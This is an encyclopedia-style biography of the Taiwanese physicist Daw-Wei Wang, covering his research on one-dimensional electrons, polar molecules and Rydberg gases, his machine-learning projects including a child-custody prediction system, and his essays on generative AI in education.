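# Daw-Wei Wang (王道維): theoretical physicist and commentator on AI in Taiwan

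## Education and research in theoretical physics, 1991 to 2017

Daw-Wei Wang (王道維) is a professor of physics at National Tsing Hua University (NTHU) in Hsinchu, Taiwan. He is known outside physics for writing and lecturing in Chinese on how generative AI affects knowledge, education and religious life, and for leading the development of AI teaching assistants at NTHU. He came to AI fairly late, having worked until 2018 in many-body physics, the study of how large numbers of interacting particles behave together.

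### Career and prizes

Wang studied physics at National Tsing Hua University (NTHU) from 1991 to 1995, then went straight to the University of Maryland, where he finished his doctorate in June 2000. His official NTHU CV, *Professor Wang, Daw-Wei*, lists postdoctoral posts at Maryland until 2002 and at Harvard until 2004. He then returned to Taiwan and spent a few months as a visiting scholar at the National Center for Theoretical Sciences. He became an associate professor at NTHU in February 2005 and a full professor in August 2010. He was also deputy director of the National Center's physics division from January 2015 to December 2020, and he became head of NTHU's counselling centre in 2016.

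The CV does not name his doctoral adviser. Academic Tree's *Sankar Das Sarma*, a page in a user-edited genealogy of researchers, lists Wang as a graduate student of Das Sarma, a condensed-matter theorist at Maryland, with the date 2000. The page is weak evidence by itself, but Das Sarma co-authored all of Wang's papers from 1999 and 2000, so he was very likely Wang's adviser.

In 2007 Wang won NTHU's research award for young faculty and the national centre's award for young theorists. In 2008 he received the Ta-You Wu Memorial Award of Taiwan's National Science Council, the Daniel Tsui Fellowship of Hong Kong University, and an award for junior researchers from Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. The Chinese version of his CV, National Tsing Hua University's *王道維 教授*, also lists a National Science Council grant for outstanding young scholars, from 2011 to 2015.

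Academia Sinica's *2008 年中央研究院「年輕學者研究著作獎」得獎人簡介* (2008) includes Wang's own account of how he moved from one subject to the next. He had worked on two parallel sheets of electrons in a semiconductor. At the right magnetic field, and with the sheets close enough, the electric force between them makes them respond as if they were one sheet, although almost no electrons cross the gap. Wang wondered where else this could happen. He, Mishchenko and Demler predicted a similar effect in two parallel wires, and after 2004 he moved to gases of very cold molecules, where the force between particles can attract as well as repel. The molecules can also be either fermions, no two of which can occupy the same quantum state, or bosons, many of which can share one.

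NTHU lists 57 of his papers from 1996 to 2017. The three below come from the beginning, middle and end of that stretch.

### Electrons in a wire

Electrons in a metal repel one another strongly, but physicists can mostly treat them as independent. Each low-energy state of the interacting electrons corresponds to a state of non-interacting electrons, so physicists can still describe single electrons, with somewhat altered properties. They call such a system a Fermi liquid. In one dimension the correspondence breaks down, as Wang, Andrew Millis and Das Sarma explain in their 2004 review, *Collective Modes and Raman Scattering in One Dimensional Electron Systems*. Electrons on a line cannot get past each other, so a push on one disturbs the rest. The basic excitations are then waves of charge and waves of spin, which move at different speeds. This state is called a Luttinger liquid. By 2000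 physicists had been developing its theory for some forty years but had made very few convincing experimental observations of it.

Quantum wires were a good place to look for a Luttinger liquid. They are channels in gallium arsenide so narrow that electrons can move only along their length. Experimenters had studied them with resonant Raman scattering, shining laser light on the wires and measuring how much energy the returning light had lost. They saw two peaks. The higher-energy peak was the plasmon, a wave of charge, as expected. The lower one was at the energy needed to excite a single electron, but a Luttinger liquid has no single-electron excitations. In *Where is the Luttinger liquid in one dimensional semiconductor quantum wire structures?*, Wang, Millis and Das Sarma asked whether Luttinger theory could still account for the lower peak.

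Sassetti and Kramer had proposed in 1998 that the lower-energy peak came from pairs of spin waves whose spins cancel. Wang and his co-authors thought the idea was reasonable but the calculation inconsistent, because it combined the excitations of a Luttinger liquid with a formula for the coupling to light that holds only in a Fermi liquid. They redid the calculation, starting from how the light scatters. An incoming photon lifts an electron from the filled valence band into the wire, and slightly later and further along, an electron drops back and emits a photon. Because the added electron is not a stable excitation of the wire, it breaks up into charge and spin waves, which changes how strongly the light couples to the wire. They described the process in terms of these waves and expanded it by the number of waves created. A single charge wave produces the plasmon peak. A single spin wave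 produces no peak, because light that keeps its polarisation transfers no spin, but two spin waves can cancel each other's spin and produce a peak at the energy of the lower one seen in experiments.

The calculated lower peak had the right energy, but even at resonance it was much weaker than the plasmon peak, while in the measurements the two could be of similar strength. Wang and colleagues concluded that the existing experiments were not in the Luttinger regime. Luttinger theory is exact only in the limit of low energy, and the Raman data probably came from higher energies, where the Fermi-liquid picture works well.

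They gave experimenters a prediction to test. As the laser is tuned away from resonance by an amount ω, the plasmon peak should weaken as ω^(−2+2α), where α measures the strength of the interaction; without interactions it weakens as ω^(−2). With α at 0.4, their estimate for the real wires, going ten times further off resonance weakens the peak about 16-fold instead of 100-fold. The formula assumes a short-ranged force, but the electric force between electrons is long-ranged, so the actual numbers would differ. No published measurement of this exponent seems to exist. Jompol and colleagues investigated the separation of spin and charge directly in a 2009 paper in *Science*, which *Ground-state electronic structure of quasi-one-dimensional wires in semiconductor heterostructures* (2015) cites, but evidence about spin and charge in other wires would not settle how to interpret the older Raman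 peaks.

### Chains of polar molecules

A polar molecule has a slightly positive end and a slightly negative end, which makes it an electric dipole. An external electric field can line up all the dipoles in a gas. Two parallel dipoles of strength d at a distance r then have the energy

E = d²(1 − 3cos²θ)/r³,

where θ is the angle between the dipoles and the line joining the two molecules. If one molecule sits directly above the other, θ is zero and E = −2d²/r³, so they attract. Side by side, θ is 90 degrees and E = +d²/r³, so they repel.

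Such a gas can collapse along the direction of attraction if it is not confined. In *Quantum fluids of self-assembled chains of polar molecules* (2006), Wang, Lukin and Demler considered a gas that a standing wave of laser light divides into a stack of flat layers, with the dipoles perpendicular to the layers. The molecules can move within a layer but cannot leave it.

Take two neighbouring layers a distance a apart, and let the upper molecule sit a distance x to the side of the lower one. Then r² = x² + a² and cos²θ = a²/r², and the energy becomes

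E = d²(x² − 2a²)/(x² + a²)^(5/2).

At x = 0 this is −2d²/a³. It weakens to about −0.18d²/a³ at x = a and reaches zero at x ≈ 1.4a, beyond which the molecules weakly repel. The upper molecule therefore has the lowest energy directly above the lower one. A molecule in the third layer has the lowest energy directly above both, where attraction to its neighbour lowers the energy by 2d²/a³ and attraction to the molecule two layers down lowers it by another 0.25d²/a³. Repulsion within each layer keeps a second molecule from settling beside the first, so the molecules form a vertical chain with one per layer. Longer chains are more tightly bound, since the energy per molecule is −d²/a³ in a pair and −1.42d²/a³ in a chain of three, and it approaches −2.4d²/a³ in a very long one.

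This arithmetic treats the molecules as points at rest, which quantum mechanics does not allow. Confining a molecule to a small spot raises its kinetic energy, so chains form only if the attraction is strong enough to outweigh the increase. The ratio of attraction to kinetic energy is U₀ = md²/ħ²a, where m is the mass of a molecule and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Wang and his co-authors used a variational method. They guessed a form for the wavefunction, with each molecule spread over a round area that is narrower in the middle of the chain and wider towards its ends, and adjusted the widths to get the lowest energy. For a stack of 81 layers, full-length chains became stable at U₀ ≈ 0.4, while pairs needed U₀ ≈ 1.6.

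They then worked out the mix of chain lengths at a given temperature, ignoring bending and the forces between chains. Chains are longer at lower temperatures, because heat favours short chains and loose molecules, which can be arranged in more ways. At low enough temperature the longest chains undergo Bose–Einstein condensation, in which a large share of them occupies a single quantum state. This happens at a lower temperature than for unchained molecules, because many of the molecules are in shorter chains. In their example the transition temperature is 0.11 in units of ħ²/ma², or about two billionths of a degree above absolute zero for the molecules and laser they had in mind. The dipole strength looked easier to achieve, since a typical molecule would give U₀ ≈ 2.8, well above the value needed for chains.

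The threshold for pairs has not held up. In *Two-dimensional scattering and bound states of polar molecules in bilayers*, Klawunn, Pikovski and Santos (2010) showed that two molecules in neighbouring layers always have a bound state, however weak the dipoles, and *Bound Dimers in Bilayers of Cold Polar Molecules* (2010) extends the result to dipoles tilted at any angle. There is therefore no threshold at 1.6, or at 0.71, which the 2006 paper gives in a footnote as the rigorous value. This hardly matters for the chains, because at U₀ = 0.4 the formula that Klawunn and colleagues derived gives a pair a binding energy of around 10⁻¹⁵ in the same units, too weak for any laboratory to keep the pair together. It matters more for a paper on two-layer systems that Wang published alone in 2007, also among the work the academy honoured. By his own summary, the interaction between layers diverges at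 a critical dipole strength because a bound state forms. If a bound state is always present, it is hard to see what happens at that point.

In 2008 Wang told Academia Sinica that laboratories should soon be able to measure the predicted effects, but *Mutual dipolar drag in a bilayer Fermi gas* (2024) notes that no experiment on ultracold molecules had yet measured how they flow, let alone how one layer drags on another. The paper also describes using magnetic atoms instead. Their dipoles are far weaker, but an experiment had brought two layers of them much closer together. The energy varies as the inverse cube of the gap between layers, so halving the gap multiplies the energy by eight.

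Experiments with polar molecules have been catching up with the theory. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of Self-Bound Droplets of Ultracold Dipolar Molecules*, produced droplets of sodium–caesium molecules that hold themselves together, and wrote that phases driven by dipole forces had until then been elusive in molecular gases. *Bilayer crystals in a polar-molecules system* (2026) lists two species that experimenters have now brought to Bose–Einstein condensation, sodium–caesium and sodium–rubidium. Wang, Lukin and Demler had suggested making chains by starting with a condensate of molecules and slowly turning up the electric field. Nobody appears to have done this in a stack of layers yet, and Gregory, Mortlock and colleagues (2026), in *Experiments with interacting ultracold polar molecules*, still call quantum simulation with molecules in optical lattices "nascent".

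### A crystal that stays a metal

By the 2010s Wang was also working on Rydberg atoms, in which a laser has lifted one electron into a very distant orbit. Such atoms affect each other over long distances. If the laser is well off the right frequency, it mixes only a trace of the Rydberg state into each atom, and the atoms then repel one another with the energy

V(r) = U₀/(1 + (r/R_c)⁶),

where U₀ now stands for the strength of this repulsion. It is nearly flat out to the radius R_c and falls off steeply beyond.

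In *Emergence of Metallic Quantum Solid Phase in a Rydberg-Dressed Fermi Gases*, Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2015) concluded that even a weak repulsion from this force can turn a gas of fermions in open space into a crystal that still conducts like a metal. *Physical Review Letters* published the paper in 2016 as an Editors' Suggestion, with Wang as the last of four authors.

Repulsion can make the atoms clump because the potential has a flat top. Moving two atoms closer together when they are already within R_c of each other adds almost no energy. The atoms can therefore save energy by bunching into clumps spaced slightly more than R_c apart, where most of the repulsion between neighboring clumps is gone. Mathematically, the Fourier transform of V(r) is negative around the wavenumber 5.3/R_c, so a density ripple at that wavenumber lowers the interaction energy.

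The four authors first calculated how the uniform gas responds to small ripples, using the random phase approximation, in which each atom feels only the average push of all the others. As the range of the force grows, the energy needed to excite a ripple of the favoured wavelength drops, and it reaches zero when

(U₀/E_F) × (k_F R_c)³ ≈ 295.

Here E_F is the Fermi energy, the energy of the fastest atoms in a non-interacting gas at absolute zero, and k_F is the corresponding wavenumber. The cubed factor is proportional to the number of atoms within range of any one atom, so even a weak force can have a large effect when there are many neighbours.

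They then assumed a crystal, let each atom move in the average field of the others, and compared the energies of different lattices. The body-centred cubic lattice, with a clump at each corner of a cube and one in the middle, had the lowest energy. For k_F R_c = 21, the crystal appeared abruptly at U₀/E_F ≈ 0.033. The product above is then about 306, close to the 295 from the first method. Li and colleagues took the agreement of two independent approaches as confirmation, but it is somewhat weaker evidence than that, since both replace the other atoms by their average and would miss the same correlations.

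For lithium-6 at a density of 10¹⁴ atoms per cubic centimetre, they found a lattice constant of 1.51 micrometres, about seven times the average distance between atoms. A cube with sides of that length holds more than 300 atoms, and the number need not be whole. This makes the crystal a metal. There is no gap above the highest filled energy level, so even a very small force can set some of the atoms moving, as with electrons in copper. The order should survive up to about a tenth of the Fermi energy, which they thought existing equipment could reach. In a trap, the crystal would form in the dense centre, and experimenters could recognise it by a sudden step in density at its edge.

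Four years later, the prediction still rested on averages that left out correlations between atoms. *Rydberg-dressed Fermi liquid* (2020) points out that there were no exact or high-quality Monte Carlo results for such fermions to compare with, and uses a method that includes those correlations. The closest experiment, reported in *Quench Dynamics of a Fermi Gas with Strong Non-Local Interactions* (2020), used lithium-6, the atom that Wang and his co-authors had proposed, and the same kind of laser dressing. But its atoms sat in a flat optical lattice, where the light effectively split them into separate rows, so the experiment could not have shown a crystal that forms by itself in three-dimensional open space.

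## Machine learning in science, law and psychology from 2018

Wang moved towards AI gradually. On his physics staff page at National Tsing Hua University, he says that in 2018 he began to work more on machine learning for basic science, the humanities and the social sciences. He gives no reason there for the change. He kept publishing ordinary physics, including two papers on superfluids in 2022. By 2018 he also held two posts outside the physics department, as joint professor of general education from 2015 and head of the counselling centre from 2016. His later projects in law and psychology are closer to those posts than to his physics, but several of his early machine learning papers were about physics and biology.

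Most of this work uses neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations containing many adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, a programmer puts in an example, such as an image, and compares the output with the right answer. An algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the network usually does well on the examples it was trained on, so researchers judge it on examples they held back.

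### Finding phase transitions in images of cold atoms

Physicists can usually tell two phases of matter apart by measuring some local quantity, such as density or magnetisation. Topological phases differ only in a property of the whole system, so local measurements cannot locate the transition between them. The simplest example is the Su–Schrieffer–Heeger model, a chain of sites along which particles hop with two alternating strengths, v and w. The chain is topological if v is smaller than w and ordinary if v is larger, so the transition is at v/w = 1. Experimenters with cold atoms can easily take a time-of-flight image. They switch off the trap, let the atoms fly apart and photograph the cloud, which shows how fast the atoms were moving.

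Other researchers had trained networks on such data to classify phases. They labelled examples from well inside each phase and placed the transition where the trained network gave each phase a probability of one half. Ho and Wang (2021), in *Robust Identification of Topological Phase Transition by Self-Supervised Machine Learning Approach*, objected that no training examples come from near the transition, so the result depends heavily on where the labelled regions end. The network would also produce a point of equal probability if there were no transition.

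Their own method needs no phase labels. The network learns to output v/w itself, which the experimenter knows for every image, from images on either side of a gap. Ho and Wang then applied it to images from inside the gap, and repeated the training many times from different random weights. Far from a transition the trained networks agree with one another. Near one their outputs scatter, and the point of greatest scatter is the candidate. Ho and Wang then moved the gap along in small steps. A candidate at a real transition stays where it is as long as the gap covers it, while a spurious one moves with the gap. If σ is the standard deviation of successive candidates and δ is the size of a step, the confidence is

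C = 1 − σ/√(σ² + δ²).

It equals 1 if all the candidates coincide. With the chain's settings, a candidate that simply moved with the gap would score about 0.14.

The table compares the two methods on this chain and two other standard models, with the confidence in brackets. The Kitaev chain is a one-dimensional superconductor, and the Haldane model describes particles on a honeycomb lattice.

| Model | Exact transition | With phase labels | Self-supervised |
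|---|---|---|---|
| Su–Schrieffer–Heeger | 1 | 1.196 (0.27) | 0.998 (0.985) |
| Kitaev | 2 | 1.969 (0.65) | 1.995 (0.97) |
| Haldane | ±5.196 | about 16% off (below 0.23) | 2.4% off (above 0.96) |

On a fourth model, a two-dimensional superfluid, the self-supervised method came within 1% of both transitions. However, Ho and Wang calculated all the images from models that physicists can solve exactly, whereas the method would be most useful for systems whose transitions nobody can calculate. Real images would also contain noise. To explain why the method works, Ho and Wang conjecture that the network approximates a hidden relation between the image and v/w, and that this relation breaks down at the transition, but they acknowledge that a more concrete theory is still needed.

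### Telling the inputs of a neuron from its outputs

A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them on through its axon. Tracing signals through a brain requires knowing which branches are dendrites and which are axons, and many microscope images do not show this. The two are especially difficult to tell apart in insects because insect neurons vary so much in shape.

*Identification of Neuronal Polarity by Node-Based Machine Learning* (Su, Chou and colleagues, 2021) used 213 fruit-fly neurons whose axons and dendrites biologists had already identified. An earlier program sorted the branch ends into clusters and then classified each cluster, so one sorting mistake could mislabel many ends. Su and colleagues instead classified each branching point separately, using nine numbers. Four measured its distance from the cell body in different ways, and five described the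 local shape, such as the curvature of the surrounding cluster. They trained a neural network and a program based on decision trees on 100 neurons and tested them on 50 others, repeating this for 20 random splits. Where a program's classification of a point was uncertain, they relabelled the point to match its neighbours.

Both programs classified about 96% of branch ends correctly, compared with 84–90% for the earlier program. Labelling every end a dendrite would have been correct 76% of the time. The distances provided most of the useful information. Without the local shape, the neural network's accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points, whereas shape alone gave 71% accuracy on the more complicated neurons.

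The same programs gave less convincing results on blowfly neurons. Su and colleagues applied the fruit-fly network to 19 of them and got 83% accuracy, which they considered decent. But these neurons had about 23 dendrite ends for every axon end, so always answering "dendrite" would have scored 96%. A version that used only local shape reached 99%. Su and colleagues cautioned that all 19 neurons came from the visual system and might have shapes that are unusually easy to classify. They learned which version worked best by checking against known answers, so a biologist studying a species without known answers would not know which version to trust.

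Wang also co-wrote papers on finding young stars from their brightness at different wavelengths and on inferring the core structure of exploding stars from gravitational waves, both of which National Tsing Hua University lists.

### Predicting child custody rulings

When divorcing parents in Taiwan cannot agree on custody, a judge decides according to the best interests of the child. The civil code lists many factors to consider, including the child's wishes and the parents' character, work and finances, but gives no formula for combining them. In September 2019 Wang and Yun-Hsien Lin (林昀嫺), a legal scholar at NTHU, presented a system that predicts the outcome. National Tsing Hua University's *An AI System to Predict the Outcome of Child Custody Cases* (2019) reports that the system is 90% accurate and is based on more than 2,000 judgments from 2015 to 2017. Lin hoped that couples who could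 see the likely ruling would settle without going to court.

National Tsing Hua University's *AI 能斷家務事？* reports an example Wang gave at the launch. A woman enters that she is her child's main carer and that the two get on well, and, in her husband's favour, that he has a proper job and can support the family. The system puts her chance of sole custody at 72%, his at 13% and the chance of joint custody at 15%. If she adds that her mother lives nearby and can help, her chance goes up.

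The US patent comes from this project. Ya-Lun Li, the team's chief data scientist, said at the launch that the system used a special labelling method that the team was seeking to patent. The inventors filed the US application in May 2020, and the patent office granted the patent in October 2022, with the university as owner. The abstract of *Method for training a decision-making model with natural language corpus* (Li, Lin and Wang, 2022) covers decisions in general and does not mention custody. The method starts from a judgment in which people have labelled the passages that give reasons. A program turns each reason into a list of numbers, joins the lists in a fixed order and trains a classifier to match the combined list to the court's decision. The fixed order matters in a custody case because the classifier has to distinguish points in favour of one parent from those in favour of the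 other.

The most detailed account of the project is *CustodiAI* (Juan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which was published after Wang's staff list stops in 2022. The study started from 1,343 rulings and kept the 529 in which both parents wanted custody. The court had awarded custody to the plaintiff in 252 of these, the defendant in 184 and both parents in 93. Legal annotators marked 4,153 passages of the judges' reasoning as favourable or unfavourable to one side, and noted which of 13 factors each passage concerned, such as the child's age or who had been the main carer.

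Juan and colleagues used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained it first to tell favourable passages from unfavourable ones, and then to predict the ruling. BERT can take in only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, while the passages from one case average about 2,500, so the program processes the points for and against each side as four separate groups and combines the results.

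In the abstract of a May 2020 talk, *Predicting Judicial Decisions on Post-divorce Child Custody by Machine Learning with NLP* (National Tsing Hua University, 2020), Wang had reported 93.2% accuracy for choosing between father and mother, and 81.5% when joint custody was a third possibility. The 2023 version reached 98.9% and 90.6%. Always answering "plaintiff" would be right in 48% of the three-way cases. The first stage of training clearly helped, since BERT without it got 83.8%. When Juan and colleagues used the first stage to teach the model to recognise the 13 factors instead, accuracy was 83.5%, so the benefit came from learning whether a passage was favourable. Joint custody remained the hardest outcome to predict. Its F1 score, which falls when the model misses such cases or predicts them wrongly, was 79%, plus or minus 8 points. The 93 cases were divided among five rounds of testing,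 so each round had only about 19.

These accuracies are probably much higher than a parent could expect. The passages come from the judgment itself, and a judge who has decided for the mother will tend to write down the reasons for that decision. The model therefore infers the verdict from its published justification, which is much easier than predicting it from what the parents know before the trial. Juan and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that lay users may not write as judges do and will get less accurate predictions. They did not report a test on parents' own descriptions, which matters most for the intended use.

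Two studies by other researchers in Taiwan suggest how much of the accuracy comes from people reading the judgments first. In *人工智慧與法律資料分析之方法與應用*, Huang and Shao (2019) used the statutory factors from 448 rulings that gave custody to one parent, and their model was right 95.7% of the time. The most important factor was who had been the main carer, followed by the child's wishes. In *以人工智慧讀取親權酌定裁判文本*, the same researchers gave a neural network parts of the rulings as plain text, without having experts extract the factors, and accuracy was about 77%.

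### Bias, and who should use the predictions

Juan and colleagues labelled the parties "plaintiff" and "defendant" to keep gender out of the data, but the labels still correlate with gender because mothers had filed 58% of the cases. The paper gives success rates of 68% for mothers and 20% for fathers, which match its other totals only if they refer to the parents who filed. A model could learn to favour plaintiffs because most of them are mothers, and then favour a father just because he had filed the case.

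To prevent this, the team added a copy of each sole-custody case with the two parties swapped, so that being the plaintiff no longer gives an advantage. The correction is sensible but limited. If judges tended to describe mothers more warmly, or to give more weight to things that mothers more often do, the model would still learn that preference from the passages. Juan and colleagues say the swap reduces the potential bias but do not report how much remains.

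Besides gender, a parent's national origin could be a source of bias. In *新住民相關親權酌定裁判書的文字探勘*, Shao and Huang compared 31 Taiwanese custody rulings involving a foreign or foreign-born parent with 85 in which both parents were Taiwanese. The vocabulary was broadly the same, and they did not conclude that the courts were unfair. However, words about leaving the country and about living conditions were more prominent in the first group. A model trained on such rulings could learn that difference whether or not it was justified.

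The system also shows users how stable a prediction is. It randomly alters words in the input 100 times and runs each version through five separately trained models, producing 500 predictions. If these vary widely, the system reports low confidence, and Juan and colleagues advise the user to add information or ignore the result. This is better than showing a single number, but it measures only how much the prediction depends on the wording and the model. All five models could agree and still be wrong about what a court would do.

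Wang noted in 2019 that courts abroad already used AI to help judges, for example to estimate whether an offender would reoffend. It is hard to see how a judge could use the custody system this way, since it works from the reasons judges write after deciding a case. Its designers meant it for parents, but parents who settle because of a prediction would be following the pattern of rulings from 2015 to 2017, including any unfair preferences in them, without a judge having looked at their case. No outside critique of the system seems to have been published, nor any study of how its predictions affect negotiations.

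In 2023 Wang won a silver medal in the Taiwan Sustainability Action Awards (TSAA), in the category for the UN goal of peace, justice and strong institutions (SDG16). His university profiles do not name the winning project. It may have been the custody system, but this is only a guess based on the category. According to National Tsing Hua University, the team's later family mediation assistant, "Le Sister", won a gold prize at the AI Junior Award in 2024.

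### The humanities AI centre

The custody project needed people who could label legal text and people who could train models, and few scholars in the humanities can do both. NTHU set up its centre for the application and development of AI in the humanities and social sciences partly to address this. The sociologist Lin Wen-Yuan (林文源) proposed the centre, and the university's research committee approved it on 5 August 2021, as National Tsing Hua University's *110學年度第 1 學期第 1 次研究發展會議紀錄（視訊會議）* (2021) records. According to the proposal, technology and commercial interests were driving AI, and scholars in the humanities could hardly develop the technical means on their own. The centre would build a shared system for labelling data, survey the available databases and bring people from different fields together. Seventeen researchers from seven of the university's colleges had agreed to take part.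 The centre's long-term aim was "public AI" (公共化AI), AI built around public values and used for public services.

Wang became deputy director in September 2021, according to his physics page. His general education page at National Tsing Hua University gives September 2016, but the minutes show that the centre did not exist until five years later. The earlier date was probably copied by mistake from the line above it, which gives September 2016 for his counselling post. He was still deputy director in May 2026, with Lin Wen-Yuan as director, according to a notice for a panel discussion, National Tsing Hua University's *114(下)通識主題座談會「人文社會與AI的協作創新」* (2026).

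### Counselling and psychiatry

Wang heads the university's counselling centre, which is part of the student affairs office. By 2020 he was listing counselling among the fields in which he applied AI, along with law, astronomy and neuroscience.

In June 2026 he spoke to the psychiatry department of Tri-Service General Hospital, a military teaching hospital in Taipei, and posted his slides as *AI科技於心理與精神醫學的應用(三總精神醫學部演講投影片)* (2026). He showed videos of three tools: a case simulator, an assistant for psychological tests and an assistant for analysing cases. The simulator is presumably for training, so that student counsellors can practise on invented clients without harming real ones. The other two need more care, because test results and case notes are confidential and a wrong interpretation could influence how a counsellor treats a client. Wang does not discuss safeguards or results for any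 of the three in his introduction to the slides.

Wang wrote that he had expected his psychological tools to have little to do with what psychiatrists need, and had assumed that invitations to give such talks came from a general interest in AI. While preparing the slides for the talk, he discussed them with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and came to think that the two fields had more in common than he had imagined. Several doctors agreed with him afterwards. He concluded that AI can connect fields through the human values and ways of communicating in their everyday work, even where their theories have little in common.

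## Essays and talks on ChatGPT, knowledge and faith from 2023

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within a year Wang was writing and lecturing about it for people outside physics. He keeps a blog on udn, the website of a Taiwanese newspaper group, where he reposts what he publishes elsewhere. He has written for general readers in Storm Media (風傳媒), a Taiwanese news site, and for Christians in the church monthly 航向月刊. He also lectures to specialists, such as computational linguists in 2023 and hospital psychiatrists in June 2026, his first audience at a medical school.

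*「AI虛擬知識」才是核心問題* (2024), an essay on education, has had about 1,300 views on the blog. *AI應用於讀經或信仰問答的挑戰* (2025), on AI and religious questions, has had about 3,100. The comments under both are mostly advertising, so they don't show what readers thought.

### Virtual knowledge

Wang makes his main argument in the Storm Media essay 迎接「後知識時代」的來臨 ("Welcoming the post-knowledge era"). He condensed the argument for ROCLING 2023, a Taiwanese computational linguistics conference, in the slides *從物理課的虛擬助教到人社領域的指令工程* (2023), and returned to it in the 2024 essay.

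The argument depends on how systems like ChatGPT produce text. A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next token from the ones before it. To answer a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train it further to make good answers more likely, and many systems can now look things up, but they can still produce fluent sentences that are false.

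Wang divides what people in education want from generative AI into reliable answers, new ideas and convenience. In the 2024 essay he calls the last two almost entirely positive, because they spare teachers and students a lot of mechanical work. Reliable answers are the difficulty, since AI cannot guarantee that its output is correct or suitable. He does not explain why this matters so much more in education than elsewhere, but a student is poorly placed to notice errors in an explanation of something she does not understand, whereas she can discard bad suggestions for essay topics.

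He calls what the model produces virtual knowledge (虛擬知識). His slides define it as text that a language model generates in response to a user's question, and that people can consult and use once the user has filled in suitable assumptions to make sense of it. Suppose a student asks how long a ball takes to fall ten metres and gets the answer 1.4 seconds. That is right for a steel ball dropped from rest, but a table-tennis ball takes noticeably longer because of air resistance. The answer is misleading unless the student knows that it leaves out air resistance.

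Wang thinks virtual knowledge has different uses in different subjects. In the sciences, one can check an answer objectively by redoing the derivation or making a measurement. In the humanities he wants a range of interpretations, and a chatbot can supply several quickly. In his slides he gives another reason not to rely on a chatbot for correct answers in the humanities: the 2023 models lacked training data in traditional Chinese and on local matters. This part of his argument has probably aged the most.

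In September 2023, a team that included Wang released a set of fifteen ready-made prompts to help with the humanities, and people had downloaded it nearly a thousand times by the time of the talk. Some of the prompts are for routine tasks such as translating or summarising a text. Others ask the model to discuss a topic from the standpoint of different disciplines, question the student Socratically, or judge whether the student's own analogy makes sense.

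The slides also describe a class taught by Lin Wen-Yuan, the humanities AI centre's director. His students were reading Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* on phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released. They worked in groups, combining ChatGPT with Google, clues in the text and their own experience. According to the slides, the discussion was broader and deeper than before, and in earlier classes it had been rare for every group to do so well.

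But most of the students' questions to ChatGPT were factual. They asked who supported the phlogiston theory, what evidence the supporters offered and which instruments had produced it. An interpretation of Kuhn based on wrong answers to these questions would have little value. So the humanities also need reliable answers, and the distinction between the two kinds of subject is less sharp than Wang suggests.

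### The post-knowledge era

Traditionally, researchers discover knowledge and teachers pass it on to learners. In what Wang calls the post-knowledge era (後知識時代), learners get much of their knowledge from AI instead of directly from teachers and researchers. Wang describes the aims of machine learning and education as close to contradictory, even when the AI makes no mistakes. Machine learning optimises a task from end to end, whereas education exists for the benefit of the person doing the task. If a chatbot writes a student's report, the student may learn nothing even if the report is excellent.

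He answers that teachers should broaden the scope of what students learn, and let students set the direction and pace and use AI to reach their own goals. He thinks students who stay passive will do worse than before, because AI's convenience will make them lazier and they will end up mediocre and replaceable.

He told the conference that universities should therefore first try generative AI in class, because they need that experience to assess it properly. In his view, guidelines from above are not enough, since the teachers themselves have to work out where AI would help. In the courses he described, students could use AI for everything except exams. He said only that further observation was needed to tell whether they would come to depend on it.

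Trying first and judging later is sensible in a physics course, where an exam without AI will soon reveal any damage and a bad term does little harm. It would be worse advice for some of his other projects, because a parent who settles a custody dispute after a misleading prediction may never find out that it was misleading.

### Students as neural networks

By October 2024, Wang thought educators were too attached to fitting AI into one teaching theory or another. In an essay that month, he objected that this only builds another robot teacher to do the current teacher's job, which leaves teaching methods unchanged and brings AI's errors into the classroom. He preferred to create a good environment in which students use AI to teach themselves, exploring widely until they find something they want to pursue.

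He explained the difference by comparing students to machines. In rule-based programming, a programmer writes the rules, such as looking for whiskers and pointed ears to recognise a cat. In the data-driven approach, the programmer trains a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures. Teaching by a fixed theory resembles the rule-based approach, because the teacher has decided the steps in advance. Students exploring with AI resemble the network, and virtual knowledge is their training data. Teachers still choose the range of the data, meaning the subject and level. They also choose the learning environment, which corresponds to the hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. The students then learn from the results, and Wang thinks only this really changes their internal parameters, the counterpart of a network's weights.

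He suggests that this may be the central paradigm shift that AI brings to education. He writes that existing theories of education are not wrong, but that too much attention to their rules may hide people's ability to adapt to new surroundings. He also says that his method may suit only some students, such as those who enjoy learning on their own initiative, and that it could have bad effects.

These doubts are well placed, because the analogy illustrates Wang's idea but gives little reason to believe it. A network learns from data only if something measures its error. Even the method that Ho and Wang called self-supervised relied on a number that the experimenter knew for every image. Wang himself says that virtual knowledge is not guaranteed to be correct, so it is like training data with an unknown share of wrong labels. A student exploring alone can check it only against her own judgment,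 which she is studying to improve. She needs an exam, an experiment or a teacher reading her work to show her errors, and that restores much of the older arrangement.

This casts some doubt on a prediction in his 2023 slides, where he sorted students by ability in the subject and ability to learn with AI. He thought students strong in both would be the best of the next generation but would not necessarily gain the most from an AI assistant. He expected those weak in the subject but good at using AI to benefit most. These students have the most room to improve, but they are also less likely than strong students to catch a plausible mistake.

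Wang points out that a neural network can always find better parameters if the data set is large enough, but students cannot read millions of examples. One purpose of a teaching theory is to help them learn from a few well-chosen examples, presented in a good order. Data-driven programs did overtake rule-based ones in recognising images and handling language, but that doesn't show whether students learn more with less guidance, which has to be tested in experiments on students.

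Wang has some early evidence from Xiao TAI, the AI teaching assistant that puts these ideas into practice. In *清華大學AI助教「小TAI」對外開放大學及高中教師試用申請* (2026), he reports from a preliminary analysis that students who discussed problems with it in depth improved markedly, while those who only asked for answers fell back relative to others. This fits his caveat about active learners, but it does not show that the discussions caused the improvement, since students who discuss problems in depth might have improved anyway.

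According to the same post, the assistant's instructions follow interactive learning theory and keep students focused on the main points. Duban, the reading assistant Wang's group made for the humanities, analyses each text with a framework from the historian Hayden White before the student starts the conversation. Both tools have a built-in theory and steer the student. If Wang counts them as the good surroundings he asked for in 2024, his two ways of teaching differ only in how much the teacher decides beforehand, which is a much smaller change than a paradigm shift.

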